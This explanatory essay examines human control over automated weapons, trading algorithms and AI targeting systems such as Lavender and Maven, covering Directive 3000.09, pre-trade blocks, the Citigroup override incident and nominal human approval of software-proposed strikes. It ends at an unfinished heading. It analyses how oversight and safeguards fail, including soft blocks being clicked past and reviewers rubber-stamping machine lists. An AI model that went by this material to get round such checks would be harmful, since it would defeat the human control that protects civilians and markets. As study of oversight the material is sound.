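The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine steers by watching video from its camera over a radio link. That link often fails near the target, because jamming tends to be strongest there and the drone drops behind trees or hills as it descends. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue without the link. The pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works. The software stores the object's appearance, finds the closest match in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre.

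The pilot chooses the target, while the machine chooses the path and decides in each video frame whether the object is still the one the pilot marked. If a tank disappears behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, a simple tracker may follow the tractor. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, long enough for someone to walk out of a doorway. The machine's authority is narrow, though, because it is locked onto a single target, and armies have accepted a similar risk for more than a century with artillery shells, which also cannot be recalled.

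Drones of this kind are now common. Auterion, a company that makes drone software, announced in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone could adjust its course after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Such a drone decides more than one that only locks onto a target, because it may choose which aircraft in a group to hit.

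Drones that may find their own targets are the most controversial. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine had captured equipment to examine, but as a party to the war it also has an interest in how others see Russian weapons. The evidence from Libya is no stronger. A 2021 UN report described the use there of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

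Wreckage rarely shows whether a weapon chose its own target, because the same hardware can attack with or without a human decision. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to complete a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. A setting or an order may be what keeps such a drone from choosing for itself, and an investigator can't recover an order from wreckage.

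### Why a smaller area is safer

Suppose a munition with one warhead searches an area for enemy vehicles. The area also holds 40 civilian vehicles, and the software has a 1% chance of wrongly classing each of them as a target. It therefore has a 99% chance of being right about any one vehicle. If the errors are independent, its chance of being right about all 40 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one error is

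1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

With only five civilian vehicles in the area, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

Engineers could achieve the same reduction by cutting the error rate per vehicle from 1% to about 0.13%, but that might take years of collecting data and retraining. A commander can achieve it in minutes by choosing an area with an eighth as many civilian vehicles. Halving the radius of a circular search area removes three quarters of its surface. Shortening the search also helps wherever there is traffic. If a new civilian vehicle arrives every 90 seconds, 40 more enter the area during an hour-long search.

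Real errors are seldom independent, because they often share a cause. Suppose that the software misclassifies 0.1% of civilian vehicles in clear weather, which occurs on nine days out of ten, and 9.1% in fog. The average error rate is still 1%. Among 40 vehicles, the chance of at least one error is about 4% on a clear day and 98% in fog, or about 13% on average. That is lower than the 33% for independent errors at the same rate, but a commander who launches in fog is almost certain to get an error. A test report that gives only the average error rate would not show this. A rule against launching in fog would remove most of the danger.

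The calculation also assumes that the 1% figure is correct. An enemy has good reason to make it wrong, for example by moving troops in civilian vans or painting military markings on scrap. The munition may look at the same vehicle dozens of times and could make an error each time, but it may also find a real target first and use its only warhead. The figure doesn't include people standing beside a correctly classified target.

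### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on these choices are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the reissue was the first major update. The central requirement of the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

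This phrase requires less than many people assume. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the words "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets human judgement as broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not have to include manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no fixed level of judgement suits every context. This flexibility is practical, since five seconds of warning and five hours call for different arrangements, but it gives outsiders little to measure a weapon against.

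The rules require testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot request input, so in practice it must end the engagement.

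An autonomous weapon that falls under the directive normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that:

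- the design allows for human judgement and for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- tests under realistic conditions have included an enemy's likely countermeasures;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves;
- trained operators can understand its controls, see its status and switch functions off;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Unintended engagements should fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials would have to judge whether 33% or 5% was tolerable in the munition example. They also have to judge whether a variant needs a new review, which it does if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. Smaller software changes need testing but no new approval. This is still stricter than California's rule for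 driverless cars, which does not require a new application for new software alone.

#### Weapons that skip the senior review

Some weapons don't need the senior approvals, although they must still meet the directive's other requirements. Operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they protect crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft, or occupied bases, and engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit this description when they intercept missiles. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel are also exempt. The wording doesn't say that the targeted equipment must be unoccupied, so an attacking boat with a crew could presumably count as materiel. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too.

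The largest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of target is not. A drone with a target lock qualifies for the exemption. Harpy does not, because it targets a type of radar, which is a general class.

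That distinction becomes unclear when the target moves. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks presumed to be from the formation, it is doubtful that a person has still selected the targets, and the directive does not settle the question. If such a search is allowed, a weapon that skipped senior review because people were supposed to choose its targets would be choosing them itself.

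The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also objected that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in the use of armed drones. The directive also excludes mines and cyber capabilities.

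Outsiders cannot easily tell what the reviews have approved. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct official denial. Congress now receives more information than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must send Congress yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must notify it of waivers and any change to the directive.

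### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. The department, which now also uses the name Department of War, appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of military AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that are reliable and controllable. It instructs the department to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Once the armed forces relied on its product, a supplier of military AI would not have the power that Waymo has to define the domain in which its cars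 operate and to narrow it overnight.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would turn parts of the directive into law, including the requirement for appropriate human judgement and the existing review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is more specific than the directive about what judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, and the department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two thirds.

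That office may soon have many more weapons to test. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to review any new weapon it studies, develops, buys or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The British organisation Article 36 is named after this provision.

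Legal reviewers usually begin by asking whether a treaty already bans the weapon. They then ask whether it causes needless suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to that last question depends on where it is used. A munition that picks out vehicles by their shape might pass for use in an empty desert but fail for use in a town, and a competent review would include that restriction in the conditions of use. To set these conditions, reviewers need test results from surroundings similar to those where soldiers will use the weapon. An overall error rate is not enough, because a weapon that errs 1% of the time overall could err more often in fog.

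The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but the American directive requires a legal review both before development and before use. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The protocol leaves the review procedure to each state and does not require publication, so other governments usually cannot find out whether a weapon such as the V2U was reviewed or what the review found. A software update can change what a weapon attacks without changing its hardware, and the protocol does not define when a modified weapon counts as new.

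A review also cannot determine whether a particular attack is lawful. Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive depends on who is there and what the attack is for. The commander who sets the area and the hours has to make that judgement each time, and with a munition like Harpy, has to make it for every place in the zone where the weapon might strike.

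## What a trading algorithm may do before it is blocked

Most limits on a trading algorithm are numbers, such as a price, a quantity or a running total. These are easier for a machine to check than a row of traffic cones, because it needs only the order and a current price to tell whether the order exceeds $50,000. Trading firms can therefore block many forbidden actions before they happen, provided that somebody has set the right limit and nobody can click past it, but Citigroup met neither condition in 2022.

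Professional trading without an algorithm is "an exception nowadays" in the EU, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. The briefing gives no percentage, and any figure would depend heavily on the definition of algorithmic trading, which is broad in the EU. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any feature of an order other than the venue, even if a trader has to authorise each order before it leaves the firm. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade.

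### From the algorithm to the order book

Suppose a trading firm wants to buy 200,000 shares that cost about €50 each, or €10 million in all. Buying them all at once would push up the price, so its algorithm splits this "parent order" into 400 "child orders" of 500 shares and sends them over the day. Each child order, worth about €25,000, has to pass a series of pre-trade controls, automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it breaks a limit. The limits below are invented for this example:

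| Check | Possible limit | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | No bid more than 3% above the last price | A bid of €500 instead of €50 |
| Maximum order value | €100,000 | An order for 5,000 shares instead of 500 |
| Maximum order volume | 2,000 shares | The same error when the price feed has failed |
| Message rate | 50 messages a second | A program that keeps sending and cancelling one order |
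| Repeated executions | 400 child orders | A program that doesn't register that it has finished |
| Position or credit | €12 million in this share | Several algorithms buying the same share at once |
| Duplicate orders | No identical order within a tenth of a second | A program that resends an order after losing the confirmation |

The firm first runs its own checks on an order. If the firm isn't a member of the exchange, the order then goes through a broker that is. The broker is responsible for orders sent under its membership and may have to cover a client's losses, so it sets limits based on how much credit it will give that client. Under EU rules, the broker's checks must be separate from the client's, and only the broker may change the settings of its checks. Separate checks are useful because a client with faulty trading software may well have faulty checks too.

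The exchange makes the last check. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires UK trading venues to set a price collar, a maximum value and a maximum volume for each instrument. *Pre trade controls*, from the Vienna stock exchange (Wiener Börse), describes the same three checks, which the exchange applies before an order enters the order book, its list of open offers to buy and sell. These checks are a poor safeguard against a firm's orders adding up to too much, because they apply to one order at a time and the exchange cannot see what the firm is buying elsewhere.

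A block can also cause a loss. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to take over its holding of 3,516,027 shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number simultaneously at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two, but only the first part, for 2 million shares at any price, reached the closing auction in time. They noticed only after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase drove up the price, which fell back the next morning and cost Citigroup $2.7 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The exchange had applied its limit correctly to each order, but Citigroup's monitoring system didn't show staff that the two orders belonged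 together.

### Why a limit on each order is not enough

Suppose an algorithm may send 20 orders a second of up to $50,000 each, and a fault makes it buy without stopping. Every order is within the size limit, and the algorithm never exceeds its permitted rate. Its exposure, if every order finds a seller, grows by

20 × $50,000 = $1 million a second.

If a person needs 30 seconds to notice the problem, work out what is happening and stop the program, exposure can reach $30 million. An automatic cap of $5 million on total exposure stops the program after five seconds, even if nobody is watching. Halving the maximum order to $25,000 would still allow $15 million of exposure in 30 seconds and would interfere with legitimate orders. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because a program kept sending orders.

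If the cap counts completed trades and confirmations arrive two seconds late, the algorithm sends another $2 million of orders before the cap takes effect. EU rules therefore require firms to count every order as soon as they send it. A cap on the net position, meaning purchases minus sales, may not stop a faulty program that buys and sells in turn, because the program may hold almost nothing while losing a little on every pair of trades. The firm therefore also needs a limit on repeated executions. It needs a limit on its combined exposure as well, because ten algorithms with separate caps of $5 million can together reach $50 million in the same five seconds.

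ESMA applies this reasoning to orders that an algorithm has split up. It considers limits on child orders alone insufficient and expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total. In the earlier example, the 401st child order would be as small and as well priced as the first 400, so only a check on the running total would show that it should not be sent.

A tight limit can halt a sound strategy on a busy day. Firms therefore have good reason to raise limits when markets are volatile, but they may forget to lower them afterwards. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, reported in *Market Access Rule* (2022) that its examinations had found weak procedures for returning temporary limits to their earlier values.

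### What the rules require

The US Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar venue. Section 240.15c3–5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires them to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

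The rule covers orders that a person types as well as those that a program generates. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person may check it by hand, but that the checks must be automatic if any electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade. The rule sets no dollar limits, so brokers choose their own, using "reasonable business judgment". They must be able to show why they chose those limits and how the limits meaningfully restrict exposure.

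The EU's main securities markets law, MiFID II, has a technical standard for algorithmic trading called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It covers more of an algorithm's life than the American rule does:

- Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from live trading and set limits on its orders, its positions and the number of instruments and venues it trades. Someone whom senior management has designated must authorise its use.
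- While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must monitor it in real time. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
- The firm must have a kill switch, which the standard calls "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders.
- Every year, the firm must assess its own compliance and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

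Real-time monitoring cannot replace an automatic cap. In the example above, an alert that takes the full five seconds arrives after $5 million of orders has gone out. If a person then needs 30 seconds to act, the total reaches $35 million.

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, so British and EU firms still have largely the same duties. The FCA has proposed moving RTS 7, the companion standard for trading venues, into its own rulebook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

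None of these rules requires a person to approve each trade, or a regulator to approve each algorithm. Regulators authorise the firm and require it to have controls, but the firm approves its own algorithms and chooses its own limits. By contrast, California decides where each company's driverless cars may operate, and senior Pentagon officials review most autonomous weapons before use. RTS 6 does require human approval if a firm still wants to send an order that a control has blocked. The firm may do this only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This is more realistic than having a person approve 20 orders a second, because a blocked order can wait while someone reviews it.

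A firm must retest an algorithm after any substantial change, but it can be hard to tell when a system that learns has changed substantially. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component. It also expects firms to account for trading signals from such systems when they set their limits. AI trading agents, which choose trades to pursue a goal, are likely to make this harder.

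### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order system had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

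The trader checked the size, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can. The hard blocks applied to single orders, and stopped any worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The basket also triggered a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, but the warning could not show its value because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A second window then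 showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended basket | Not stated | $58 million |
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
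| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, spreading the sales over the day in small pieces, which did much to limit the damage. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received, at an average of about $1.7 million a second. At that rate, it took about 35 seconds to sell the total the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

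The people assigned to watch the algorithm didn't stop it. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's position was wrong and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering desk's staff phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

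The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have prevented the incident. Without one, 349 orders, each just under the $2 billion single-order limit, could have totalled almost $700 billion. Within days Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million, which still allowed 349 orders to total about $87 billion. It added a $4 billion hard block on baskets on 13 May.

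Under another limit, Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. At 5%, the system would have suspended more of the orders.

The FCA fined the subsidiary £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, together about £61.6 million after 30% discounts for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. It also faulted the bank for testing each system separately without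 following a trade through all of them. Such a test could have shown how far a mistaken basket would get.

### How well firms comply

The crash prompted a wider check of European firms. ESMA (2024) announced in January that it would review pre-trade controls with national regulators, after sending questionnaires to a sample of firms. ESMA finished the review in July 2025 and found that most firms had built such controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

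ESMA responded with the February 2026 briefing, and several of its points match the failures at Citigroup. ESMA does not accept a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders must not get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block require some active input, such as re-entering the order's details, which would have given the trader in London another chance to notice the wrong field. The briefing adds no binding requirements (ESMA, 2026), so its effect depends on how national regulators use it.

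British findings were somewhat better. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server so that an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in oversight and testing. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms' simulations covered too narrow a range of market conditions, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms poorly understood how those had been developed.

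The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, formal assurances that they would make the necessary improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). By September 2025 the regulator had not requested any more data to follow up the review.

Ten specialist firms may not represent large banks, whose orders pass between many desks and systems. The FCA also relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. These are more useful for checking whether existing controls work than for finding missing ones. Citigroup's own auditors examined 19 controls on the trading desk's business in 2018, four years before the crash. They judged four badly designed but found all 19 operating effectively.

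## When software proposes targets and a person approves them

The Citigroup trader who clicked "OK" formally approved every order in a $444 billion basket without deciding on each one. The same can happen in war when officers approve attacks that software has proposed. A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. It doesn't fire weapons, so it formally has less authority than a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. But if officers approve its proposals in seconds, the software may in effect be choosing whom to attack.

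### From raw data to a strike

The process starts with data. Drones film roads and buildings, satellites photograph them, and intelligence services collect phone calls, phone locations and social media contacts. Software matches these records by time and place and shows them on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version of the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

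A model then searches the data for possible targets. To find objects, it compares images with labelled examples and draws a box around anything that resembles, say, a missile launcher. To find people, it picks out features that are common among known fighters, such as changing phones often, and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Somebody has to choose the score at which a person becomes a candidate for attack, and that choice can add thousands of people to the list at once without anyone selecting them individually.

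The software may also rank the candidates, for example by military value. If analysts have time to examine only 50 of 500 candidates, the ranking largely determines which 50 they see.

An analyst reviews each proposed target. The review is most useful when the analyst has evidence that the model lacked, such as a recent photograph of the building. An analyst who sees only the data behind a score will tend to find that the data support it.

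Staff then make the legal and damage estimates. Central Command keeps "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and a specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to targets, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*. Staff also estimate how many civilians the attack would kill, and a commander judges whether that number is excessive for the target. Setting a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for a whole class of targets is quicker, but then nobody judges whether the number is excessive in each case.

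Finally, a commander signs, and a pilot or missile crew attacks. The signature looks the same however carefully people carried out the earlier steps. In practice, authority passes to the software when officers attack a listed target unless they find a reason to spare it, but lack the time or information to find one.

### Gospel and Lavender

Reports from the war in Gaza describe two such Israeli systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings that the army believes militants use, and Lavender marks people. Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", according to a report cited in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

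Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation carried out with the Israeli news site Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

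About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Before bombing a junior suspect's home, they had to check only that the suspect was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each and had "zero added value as a human". Another program, Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a suspect came home. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect.

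Israel's military, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify every target and that staff assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

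The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with footage, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture by the head of a military data science centre. He described a system that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also said that people made the final decisions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) noted that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

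How officers reviewed those targets is much less certain. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20-second figure appears to come from one. Their accounts also conflict on timing. One officer said that mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, but others said the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists came at about the end of that period. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out that outsiders cannot fully check any of this unless the military gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and concluded that they used faulty data and inexact approximations.

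### How many errors reach approval

Suppose a list has N names, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of wrong names that they approve is

N × e × (1 − c).

With the figures +972 Magazine reported, N is 37,000 and e is 10%, so the list contains 3,700 wrong names before review. The table shows what 20 reviewers working ten hours a day could do with the list, using invented shares of errors caught.

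| Time per name | Total review time | Days needed | Errors caught (assumed) | Wrong names approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 | 10% | 3,330 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 15 | 40% | 2,220 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 93 | 70% | 1,110 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 370 | 90% | 370 |

These figures show why it is hard to review a long list carefully. The same 20 reviewers could spend two hours on each of 1,000 names and finish in ten days. At the same rates, they would approve ten wrong names. The figures are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, and an attack on a home could kill many people besides the suspect.

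More time helps only if reviewers look for the errors the system makes. One officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking that the target is male would catch none of those mistakes. If 80% of the wrong names belonged to men, reviewers who checked only sex would still approve 2,960 of them, even if they judged every person's sex correctly and spent an hour on each name.

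The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If the hand-checked sample had 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% because of sampling error alone. The rate also depends on the threshold. The officer who described the 20-second checks said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", which brought in police and civil defence workers. Suppose 10,000 of the 37,000 names came from a lower threshold at which 30% were wrong, and 10% of the rest were wrong. The list would then contain 5,700 wrong names, although the army's test result would still be 90% accuracy.

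The error rate also depends on what counts as wrong. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the system's training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". If the people who checked the sample used the same loose label, they could have counted a civilian as a correct identification.

### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 so that software could analyse drone video that nobody had time to watch. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, now covers most of the process from detection to strike. A user can select an object that the software has detected, compare the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, let users query the data in ordinary language, and such models can also suggest courses of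 action, according to CSIS.

According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using advanced AI tools but did not name them, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

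Other details are less firmly established. The claim that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, comes from the Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance.

#### How much time people had

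Nobody has published how long American reviewers spent on each target, but a boast by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gives some indication. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted him as saying that work on a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks in 2026. Assuming a 40-hour week, the time per target fell from roughly 50 to 100 hours to about five minutes.

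Much of the time saved had been spent gathering data. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that staff once spent 97% of their time on this and 3% on analysis. At that rate, 50 to 100 hours of work per target would include one and a half to three hours of analysis, still many times more than five minutes. The comparison is rough, since Sankar was promoting a product and other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards, but it suggests that the software replaced some of the analysis as well as the data gathering.

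A fast campaign can still leave time for careful review. After three weeks the Americans were attacking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor. Spending two hours analyzing each of 500 targets would take 100 people working ten-hour shifts, which a large command could provide. Staff can also prepare many targets before a war. But the software's advocates promote it as a way to use fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

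The software also made errors that reviewers needed to catch. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS reports that the system has improved greatly since 2024. These figures measure how often the software recognises objects correctly, which is only part of deciding whether to attack them.

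A 2019 strike in Barisha, Syria, shows the difference between detecting a vehicle and establishing that the people in it are fighters. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, it was carrying three farm labourers home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

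#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Klare put the toll at more than 170. A US official told the Washington Post that the military's initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

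Accounts of what caused the school strike differ in emphasis. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. A Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said investigators found that staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note about the site and that the relevant computer systems did not share data. O'Connor cited media reports that also mentioned too much reliance on AI.

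These explanations are compatible. People may have left an old record in a database, and software may have quickly added it to a strike plan. No official account has established whether Maven proposed the school. If the screen showed only the old record, even a careful reviewer could have approved the target. For errors of this kind, c in the formula can be close to zero however much time reviewers have, unless somebody looks at newer evidence.

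### What a person's approval is worth

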